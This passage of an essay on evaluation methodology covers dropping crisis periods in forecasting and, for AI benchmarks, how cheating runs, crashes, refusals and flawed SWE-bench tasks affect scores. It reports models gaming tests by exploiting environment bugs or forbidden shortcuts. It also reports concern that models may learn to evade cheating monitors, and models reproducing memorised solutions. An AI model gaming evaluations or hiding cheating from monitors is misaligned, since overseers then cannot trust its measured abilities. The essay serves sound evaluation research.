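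Some people do this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured the answers to maximise the chance of winning. AI systems could produce the same result without any such plan. If a benchmark's questions depend on five independent coin-toss events, and 32 overconfident systems each guess all five at random, on average one system will get every event right. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it was unclear whether AI forecasters made such bets, because the models' answers were often inconsistent with one another.

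Benchmarks can contain large groups of related questions. In Paleka and colleagues' breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half came from a single database of armed conflict. These covered many countries, so one war would affect only some of them. Another 509 were about whether a share or fund would close higher on a later date than on the day forecasts were due. A market crash between those dates would make most of these resolve to No, and a system that happened to give low probabilities to price rises would look skilful.

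Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that a given election or war is an open question in only one of them. An entrant who bets on one coin-toss event per period has a 50% chance of guessing right once, but only a 12.5% chance of guessing right three times in a row. A larger question set would not solve the problem, since an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects almost everything.

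Analysts should also calculate margins of error by event rather than by question. They can do this by redrawing the list of questions at random many times, allowing repeats, and counting how often each forecaster leads. If they redraw single questions, nearly every new list contains about 60 on the war, but if they redraw whole events, the war is missing from about 37% of the lists, and A leads on those. B's lead is therefore much less secure than it would seem from the count of 300 questions.

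Well-documented precedents from AI forecasting are hard to find. The 2025 shutdown led to one of the annulments in Bosse and colleagues' test, but the problem there was missing data, so the case is little help in deciding what to do when a war or a crash produces dozens of surprising answers.

### What economists did about 2020

A much better-documented case comes from economics. The US unemployment rate rose by about ten percentage points in April 2020, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. Economists had to decide whether to include such months when fitting their models and when grading their forecasts. The arguments for excluding them are much stronger for fitting than for grading.

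Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, studied the fitting problem. A VAR, or vector autoregression, predicts several economic series from the recent values of all of them. Their version adds a factor, s, for the size of the shocks in each month t:

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here y is the list of series, C and the Bs are the numbers to estimate, and ε is an ordinary month's surprise. The factor is 1 before March 2020, takes separate values in March, April and May, and then fades. Lenza and Primiceri estimated those three values at about 17, 70 and 20. Their method weights each month by one over the square of its factor, so April 2020 gets about 1/4,900 of a normal month's weight.

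When Lenza and Primiceri treated three crisis months of 2020 as ordinary data, their model's predictions exploded. Dropping those months gave almost the same estimated relationships as their own method, so they considered this acceptable for estimating those relationships. But a model fitted without those months expects shocks of the usual size to resume at once, and they wrote in an earlier version of the paper that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty" about the months ahead. *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, the journal version published in 2022, says only that it "may underestimate" that uncertainty.

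Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, were more willing to drop the data and recommended leaving March to June 2020 out of the fit but using everything afterwards. In their tests, Lenza and Primiceri's method gave similar central forecasts but unreasonably wide ranges, because the shock factor faded too slowly. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, found it best to discount most, but not all, of the information from those months.

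None of this is a reason to leave 2020 out of a forecaster's record. Schorfheide and Song published a forecast every month from April 2020 to August 2021, and their evaluation includes the months they dropped when fitting the model. In April 2020, the model predicted that US output would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4%. In May, the model predicted that output would still be 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2021, but by then it had recovered fully. From July 2020 onwards, the model did about as well as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters.

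Excluding a crisis period from the data used to fit a model changes the model's later forecasts, so the choice can be tested by how accurate those forecasts are. Schorfheide and Song could defend their exclusion by pointing to the months after June 2020. Excluding the period from scoring can't be tested this way, because it removes the results that would have counted against the forecaster.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) gives results with and without the pandemic. The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for forecasts made a year ahead. This is a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses.

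| Forecast | 2015–25, pandemic included | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Inflation | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Wage growth | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The pandemic quarters must account for nearly all of the 5.1 figure for GDP growth, because its square is 26, compared with 0.25 and 2.25 for the calm years and the period since 2022. The figure therefore describes neither of those periods. *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*, a study of euro-area growth forecasts, argues that errors this large cannot be "swept under the carpet", as often happened after earlier recessions, and that evaluators should be open about how much a few extreme observations drive their results.

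The Bank leaves the pandemic out of some of its other tests, including the test of whether its GDP forecasts were too high or too low on average. The report says that the excluded window generally runs from the first quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2022. The accompanying technical paper, *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), ends it one quarter earlier. This shows how easily the dates of a window can shift when analysts choose them afterwards. The difference may not matter much, and outsiders can check because the Bank has published its code and data.

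### A threshold set in advance

Electricity companies have a similar problem with storms, and their industry has a rule for it. IEEE 1366, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, measures reliability partly by SAIDI, the total minutes of power cuts that customers suffered divided by the number of customers served. The standard identifies "major event days" from a company's own history. Analysts take up to five years of daily SAIDI figures, ignore days with no power cuts, and take the natural logarithm of each remaining figure. With α as the average of those logarithms and β as their standard deviation, the threshold for the following year is:

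T = exp(α + 2.5β)

Any day above T is a major event day, which the company analyses and reports separately. If α is −1 and β is 1.2, for example, T is exp(2), or about 7.4 minutes per customer. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, about 0.6% of days exceed the threshold, or slightly more than two a year. In this example, those days would account for about 10% of all the minutes lost.

The rule prevents a company from declaring a storm exceptional merely because its own results were bad, but whether the storm is excluded still depends on those results. If the same storm hits two companies with this threshold, one that has maintained its lines well might lose seven minutes of power per customer, which count in its ordinary figures, while one that has neglected its lines loses nine, which are excluded. A company with a history of long power cuts also gets a higher threshold, because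 the formula defines "exceptional" relative to the company's own past.

Copying this rule directly would be a poor choice for forecasting. If organisers applied it to each forecaster's daily penalties, it would remove everyone's worst days and none of their luckiest. Applying it to an external measure, such as stock-market volatility, would at least remove the same days for everyone. But if organisers took that measurement after the forecasts were due, they would still be removing shocks that the forecasters should have allowed for. The formula is better suited to choosing days to report separately, as the standard itself requires, alongside the full total.

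### Emphasising extremes without selecting them

Scoring forecasters only on the crises that occurred rewards exaggeration, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows that selecting cases by their forecasts can also give forecasters a reason to misstate what they expect. Suppose a weather agency wants to compare two forecasters on heavy rain, so it scores only the hours for which either forecast at least 20 mm. A forecaster could then forecast 20 mm just to include an hour on which they expect to do better than their rival.

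Taggart's solution is to score every hour but split the squared error into a part below the threshold and a part above it. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold a, the upper part is:

Upper part = max(y − a, 0)² − max(x − a, 0)² − 2(y − x) × max(x − a, 0)

The table applies this formula with a threshold of 20 mm.

| Forecast | Actual rain | Squared error | Part above 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
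| 15 mm | 30 mm | 225 | 100 |
| 25 mm | 10 mm | 225 | 125 |
| 5 mm | 10 mm | 25 | 0 |

The missed downpour in the first row and the false alarm in the second are both penalized. A forecaster who always predicted heavy rain would be penalized in every dry hour, so reporting the honest average remains the best strategy.

Forecasts that give a whole range of probabilities have an equivalent, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. With F(z) as the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, it is:

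Score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise, so the squared term is the Brier score for the threshold z. The weight w(z) determines how much that score counts. For example, an evaluator interested in high inflation could set the weight to 1 above 5% and 0 below it. Forecasters would then be scored on how well they predicted whether inflation would exceed 5%, 6%, 7% and so on, even in years when it stayed at 2%.

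The score remains proper because its weights depend on the thresholds and not on what happened. A tournament can do the same by giving all its questions about war extra weight from the start, including in peaceful years. However, these scores cannot make up for a short record. If no crisis occurs during the test, they can show who exaggerated the danger but not who would have predicted a real crisis.

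### Baselines and separate figures

A shock makes forecasting harder for everyone, so another approach is to compare each forecaster with a simple baseline over the same period. The Bank of England divides the errors of several alternative forecasts by its own. For GDP growth a year ahead, with the pandemic included, a model that uses only past GDP growth had errors 1.3 times as large as the Bank's, and the average outside forecaster's errors were about as large as the Bank's. The Bank's very large errors therefore don't show that it was worse than its peers. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, the European Commission economists Axioglou, Ratto and Roman (2025) used a similar test on the Commission's forecasts through the pandemic and the energy crisis. They found that the forecasts tended to beat naive ones that repeated the latest figure.

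One of the Bank's baselines is a VAR fitted with Cascaldi-Garcia's method, which discounts the pandemic data, but the Bank still counts the pandemic when it compares that model's GDP forecasts with its own. Including those quarters can also help a good forecaster, whose best work may fall within them. For growth over the four quarters ending in the current one, the three models' errors were about three times the Bank's, which the Bank attributes to its staff's judgement during the pandemic.

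These comparisons only partly control for shocks. Abiry and colleagues argue that they do so because the models are vulnerable to shocks "in the same way", but in spring 2020 the professional forecasters in Schorfheide and Song's comparison came much closer than the model to the actual fall in output. The forecasters had an extra week or two and could use news that was not yet in the economic data. A weak baseline can therefore make an ordinary forecaster look good in a crisis.

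A baseline also can't settle the contest between A and B. Subtracting the same baseline score from both leaves the gap between them unchanged, and dividing both by it leaves their order unchanged. A baseline is most useful for comparing one forecaster's results across different periods, because it shows whether a bad year was bad for everyone.

Sometimes an evaluator can estimate how much of an error came from the shock. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for inflation in late 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. Its staff put the actual energy prices into a model and found that those prices explained about four of the points. This is more informative than excluding the whole error, because the evaluator can still examine the half that energy prices don't explain. But the Bank had revised the model since 2021 to handle energy better, so the 2021 version might have given a different answer.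 The method also requires a model that can be rerun, which rules out most human forecasts.

Separate figures for calm and crisis are simpler, and they would show readers of the 300-question contest that A was better on ordinary questions and B on the war. Each figure should come with the number of events it covers, because 60 questions about one war sound like much stronger evidence than they are. The right periods depend on what is being forecast. In the Bank's results, 2022–25 was a partial return to normal for GDP growth but the worst period shown for inflation.

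An error figure that excludes a surprise should also be compared with past errors that exclude surprises. The US Congressional Budget Office (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection of federal revenue for 2025 was 6% too low, or 4% too low without customs duties, which had risen sharply with new tariffs. Its average error in past years was 6%. Comparing the 4% figure with that average is unfair because the office's table doesn't make similar exclusions for surprises in earlier years.

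## Deciding which runs count in a capability evaluation

If an AI system fails a task because the computer crashed, the evaluators can run the task again, whereas nobody can rerun 2020 for the forecasters. But the evaluators still have to decide which runs to repeat, and that choice can inflate the system's score, just as dropping a bad year inflates a forecaster's.

Evaluators may call a run invalid because the machine failed, the run hit a time or memory limit, or the system refused the task or cheated. In each case, they can score the run as a failure or a success, drop it, or repeat it.

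Suppose a system attempts a task 100 times. It solves the task honestly in 30 runs, fails honestly in 35, and cheats in 35.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 30% |
| Dropped | 46% |
| Run again until honest | about 46% |
| Scored as successes | 65% |

Replacing cheating runs with new ones gives the same result, on average, as dropping them, because the new runs come from the same mix and the evaluators still keep only the honest ones. Rerunning also gives every task its full number of runs, but it doesn't work if the system cheats every time.

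The right figure for the system's ability depends on when it cheats. If it cheats in a random 35% of runs, whether or not it could have solved the task, the honest runs are a fair sample and its ability is about 46%. If it always tries honestly first and cheats only when stuck, all 35 cheating runs would have failed without the cheating, and its ability is 30%. Both cases produce the same counts, so evaluators can't tell them apart without reading what the system did. If they have caught every cheat, they at least know that its ability is between 30% and 65%.

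### How METR fits a time horizon

In this example, the treatment can move the score on a single task by at most 35 percentage points. It can move a time horizon much further, because METR gets the horizon from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They first turn every run into a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, they set a pass mark based on human performance. They then fit this formula to each system's results:

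P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than h. If the ratio is five, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. They calculated the margin of error by randomly resampling the groups of related tasks, the tasks and the runs 10,000 times.

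METR also excludes failed human attempts when it calculates t, the human time for a task. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these failures would raise the AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated pace of progress hardly changes, because the adjustment raises the horizons of old and new systems alike.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes but follows METR's assumption fairly closely elsewhere.

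For a strong system, the horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks. In another invented example, the test has only one-hour and 16-hour tasks. The system solves 90% of the one-hour tasks without cheating. In every 100 runs on the 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 25 and cheats in 35.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Fitted horizon |
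|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Dropped | 62% | 34 hours |
| Scored as successes | 75% | 256 hours |

In the last row, the odds of success are nine to one at one hour and three to one at 16 hours, so making a task 16 times longer divides the odds by three. Making it 16 times longer again gives even odds, which puts the horizon at 256 hours. The evaluators have no task close to that length, and a small change in the 75% success rate at 16 hours would change the estimate by hundreds of hours. If the system had cheated in every 16-hour run and the evaluators had dropped all of those runs, they could not have estimated a horizon from the one-hour tasks alone.

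### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers it cheating for a model to improve its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Its reviewers detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model they had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

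| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Dropping runs gives the model neither credit nor blame, but it left METR with no data for several of its most useful long tasks. That is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) had enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Losing the same number of short tasks would have mattered much less, since a model with a horizon of many hours is expected to solve most short tasks anyway.

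Dropping the runs in which Sol cheated also made the estimated horizon too long if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, and nobody can tell from the three estimates whether it did.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. According to its page of current results, its suite does not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are unreliable. The 11.3-hour figure is within the reliable range, but its interval extends beyond that range, and the figure depends on how well METR detected the cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using slightly different instructions might have obtained a different horizon for the same model.

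A good argument supports the standard rule. METR labels a task as 20 hours long because a person would need about 20 hours to do it properly. A model that finds a forbidden shortcut has done something else, which may have been much easier, and scoring that as a success credits it with 20 hours of work. The rule's weakness is that it treats the model as unable to do a task it may never have seriously attempted.

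METR's rule affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The rule is the same for every model, but it turns more of Sol's runs into failures. If Sol could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, the comparison understates its ability.

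METR still reached a conclusion about safety. Based on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR states that the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions.

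### When the treatment mattered less

Sol's result was unusual compared with METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. In that evaluation, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. Scoring those 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from ten hours to six. That is a large effect for 4% of the runs, but the two horizons differ by a factor of only 1.4, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

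METR also tried the most generous treatment it could justify. It counted the cheating as success and removed seven tasks that seemed defective, which gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even this far from concerning, so its safety conclusion did not depend on how it treated the cheating. The same approach could not provide that reassurance for Sol, whose horizon under the most generous treatment was over 270 hours.

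Detecting cheating also introduces errors. Nearly half of the monitor's flags for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false alarms, and without review those runs would have been wrongly scored as failures. In an earlier test, the monitor caught 95% of known cases from other models. METR's rule counts detected cheating as a failure, which lowers a model's horizon, but any cheating the monitor misses counts as a success and raises it.

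A fall in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. If the models really are more honest, their horizons would be easier to measure. But METR wrote in its Sol evaluation that a sharp fall in such behaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

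Adding longer tasks would help with the shortage of data, because evaluators could discard a few and still have data for the top of the curve. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But if a model cheats on most of the new tasks too, evaluators will face the same choice as with Sol.

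### Crashes caused by the machine or by the agent

Nobody wants to penalize a model for a machine failure, but it can be hard to tell what caused the failure. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, examines this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents write programs, install software and run tests.

Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed a container the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, while the leaderboard's host let containers exceed it briefly.

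To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks each time. It gives error rates for these settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
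| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented almost two-thirds of the crashes but did not clearly improve the score. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading towards a correct solution when it ran out of memory. Dropping the crashed runs would therefore have inflated the score. If the success rate were 50%, for example, dropping 5.8% of runs as machine failures would raise it to 53.1%, and most of that gain would be undeserved.

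Above three times the recommended amount, the extra resources changed what the benchmark measured. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost four. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than half of that rise must have come from runs that would not have crashed. The agent could install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, so it could solve tasks in ways that were impossible with fewer resources.

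In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, the agent's own choices can cause a crash. Some AI models start by installing many data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with the basic tools already available and stay within the memory limit. If that limit is a deliberate part of the test, the agent that crashed failed to work within it, but it's fairer to attribute the crash to the machine if the host killed the container over a momentary spike that other hosts would have allowed.

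Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource levels for each task, one that the host guarantees and a higher one at which it kills the container. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels do not differ detectably. Evaluators could then rerun a task if its container crashes before reaching the upper limit, and score a failure if the container is killed at that limit. If one model's runs crash three times as often as another's on the same machines, the model's own behaviour is probably part of the cause.

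### Running again without cherry-picking

Even when a machine fault is real, repeating the affected runs can bias the score if evaluators look for the fault only in failed runs. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and a logging fault affects 10% of its runs without changing any result. If the evaluators inspect only the failures, they find the fault in 5% of all runs and repeat those. On average, half of the repeats succeed, which raises the score from 50% to 52.5%. If they repeat every affected run, including the successes, the expected score stays at 50%.

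Repeating a whole evaluation also tempts evaluators to keep the best score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. When they scored a model on one run per task, the result varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points. An evaluator who runs the test twice and keeps the better score would therefore gain about 0.85 points on average by luck.

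Gains of this size can change a ranking. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. But the effect of resources varies by benchmark. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times as much memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, the score rose by only 1.54 points.

Changing the evaluation software can also affect a horizon. When METR moved to a new system in January 2026, it reran its older tasks with five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both changes were well within the margins of error and far smaller than the differences between the three treatments of Sol.

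### Time limits and refusals

Evaluators face much the same question with time limits as with memory limits. Excluding runs that time out is particularly misleading because long tasks, which tend to be harder, time out more often. Scoring those runs as failures is reasonable once evaluators have shown that more time would make little difference. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond five million, so counting its unfinished runs as failures was unlikely to hide much ability.

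Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of resources, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers note one partial exception, Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens across the benchmark, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so some of these failures may have been due to the configuration, and a rerun with the setting on would show how many.

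Changing a limit for one model and keeping the other models' old results would be unfair. Terminal-Bench therefore treats any change to the agents' time, memory or instructions as a new version that requires new runs. If a change affects only the grading, such as closing a loophole in the checker, the maintainers can regrade the existing runs.

Refusals now account for many of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0. They differ from other failures because a model that declines a task may be able to do it. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. This avoids penalizing models that refuse, but it also denies credit to models that would have done the work. A customer with similar work would want to know which models will do it.

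Scoring refusals as failures can be dangerous in a safety assessment, because the refused tasks may be the ones that would reveal a harmful ability, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR access to what METR calls a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably for this kind of testing.

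### Choosing a treatment by purpose

Whether a run should count can depend on who is using the evaluation. A safety assessor wants to know what a system could do under favourable conditions, and for the assessor, underestimating this is worse than overestimating it. A customer comparing products wants to know how much usable work each one will deliver within a budget.

| What went wrong | Safety assessment | Product comparison |
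|---|---|---|
| The machine failed for reasons unrelated to the system | Repeat every affected run, including successes | The same, but count outages of the seller's own service as failures |
| The run hit a time, memory or output limit | Raise the limit until scores stop improving, then count as a failure | Count as a failure under the limits the customer would set |
| The system refused | Test a version without the safeguards, or give the range with refusals scored both ways | Count as a failure if the request was legitimate |
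| The system cheated | Close the loophole and run again, or give the range with cheating scored both ways | Count as a failure, since the customer did not get the work they asked for |

A safety assessor can be reassured by a range only if its upper end is low. For a model like Sol, the assessor needs better runs or other evidence.

The table omits dropping runs because rerunning them usually works as well and leaves no task without data. When reruns are too expensive, dropping a few runs does little harm if the cause was random and every task keeps most of its data. Kwa and colleagues planned eight runs per model per task but ended up with slightly fewer in some cases because of infrastructure failures.

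## Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark

Repeating a run does not help if the task itself is faulty. Its tests may reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Evaluators who notice the fault can repair the task, delete it or leave it alone. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, is the best-documented case.

Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass all the hidden tests, which check that it solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

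### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 16% of the old benchmark, but it solved 33.2% of the new one. A jump like that could mean that the developers had removed impossible tasks, or just hard ones. OpenAI therefore grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for them. Scores rose within the groups, most clearly in the two easiest, so a shift towards quick tasks could not explain the whole jump. However, the developers also removed some tasks that GPT-4o could solve. If the 500 are typical of the tasks that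 survived, its success rate on the discarded ones was about:

(16% − 0.317 × 33.2%) / 0.683 = 8%

OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous. It was also one-sided, because the developers rated each task for two defects that make good work fail: a vague description and tests that reject valid solutions. They had only a free-text field for reporting tests that were too easy to pass.

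### Scores on 477, 484, 489 and 500 tasks

Some developers could not run all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9%, but the score excludes 23 tasks whose solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484.

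GPT-5's 74.9% of 477 tasks amounts to 357.3 solved tasks. Its score on all 500 depends on the missing 23.

| The 23 omitted tasks | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 74.9% |
| All failures | 357.3/500 = 71.5% |
| All successes | 380.3/500 = 76.1% |

Two days before the GPT-5 launch, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5% for that model on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. To stay ahead on the full set, GPT-5 would have had to solve 16 of the 23 omitted tasks. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17, so doing slightly worse on those tasks would have put it behind.

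OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, states that GPT‑4.1's score of 54.6% falls to 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks count as failures. The GPT-5 announcement lists the 23 tasks by name but gives no score that counts them as failures.

To test the effect of its 16 exclusions, Epoch AI used the SWE-bench developers' results for GPT-5 Mini. The developers had reported a score of 59.9% on all 500 tasks, which would have been 59.8% without the 16. Those figures imply that GPT-5 Mini solved about ten of the 16, much the same rate as on the rest. The exclusions could raise a score by as much as 3.2 points, but only for a model that solved every other task and none of the 16. Epoch AI considers a large effect unlikely because 11 of the 16 tasks had at least one successful run.

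This is reassuring about excluding tasks for technical reasons, such as a test that needs internet access. Evaluators can identify such tasks before any model attempts them. The check covers only one model and not OpenAI's 23 tasks, but the effect on GPT-5's score was probably also small. If GPT-5 would have solved between half and nine-tenths of those tasks, its full score would have been between 73.8% and 75.6%, so it could still have ranked above or below Claude Opus 4.1.

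### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

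They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not have. One task was to improve the handling of Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features missing from the description. One of these tasks came from a patch that had fixed three separate problems, but its description mentioned only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

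Reviewing only a model's failures is a poor way to correct its score, though it was a sensible way to answer OpenAI's question. Tests can fail a correct patch or pass a wrong one, and reviewers will find the second kind of mistake only among the passes. OpenAI's reviewers never examined the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Deleting a task that a model failed can only raise the model's score, so an audit confined to failures pushes scores upwards even if all its verdicts are right.

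The table shows how far this could go for a model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks.

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 400/500 = 80.0% |
| 82 flawed tasks deleted, all of them failures | 400/418 = 95.7% |
| 82 flawed tasks deleted, of which the model had passed 31 | 369/418 = 88.3% |
| 82 failures deleted, and one in five of the passes struck out as wrong | 320/418 = 76.6% |

The second row is the extreme case. The third is more realistic, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. The last row also applies an error rate from a study of passing patches, described below, which brings the score below the uncorrected one.

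### Whether a flawed task is unfair to every model

If a task's tests require a function name that its description doesn't mention, the task is faulty for every model. Removing it from every model's score might therefore seem to favour nobody. OpenAI also chose the tasks based on o3's failures, not those of a newer model it was trying to promote.

Flawed tasks do not lower every model's score equally. Suppose two models each solve 400 of 500 tasks, 82 of which are flawed. The first model fails all 82 flawed tasks, and the second passes 42 of them. After the flawed tasks are removed, the first model scores 400/418, or 95.7%, and the second scores 358/418, or 85.6%, so two models that were tied are now about ten points apart.

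Whether that gap is fair depends on how the second model passed. It may have worked out from the surrounding code what the tests required, in which case deleting the task discards evidence of skill. Or it may have reproduced the answer from its training data. OpenAI found signs of such memorization. One task involved Django, a tool for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions when probed.

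Later results are further evidence that the 82 tasks are not equally impossible for every model. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418/500, or 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* recorded 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, so that model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Deleting all 82 would put its score between 96.4% and 100%, but could raise an older model's score by almost 16 points.

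OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because of the memorised answers, and recommended that other developers do the same. It did not publish corrected scores, so its one-sided audit inflated nobody's result. But someone else could inflate old results by deleting the tasks OpenAI listed as flawed. The 59.4% is also easy to misread as a share of the whole benchmark, when it covers only the audited tasks. The audit establishes only that at least 82 of all 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

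### Wrong patches that passed

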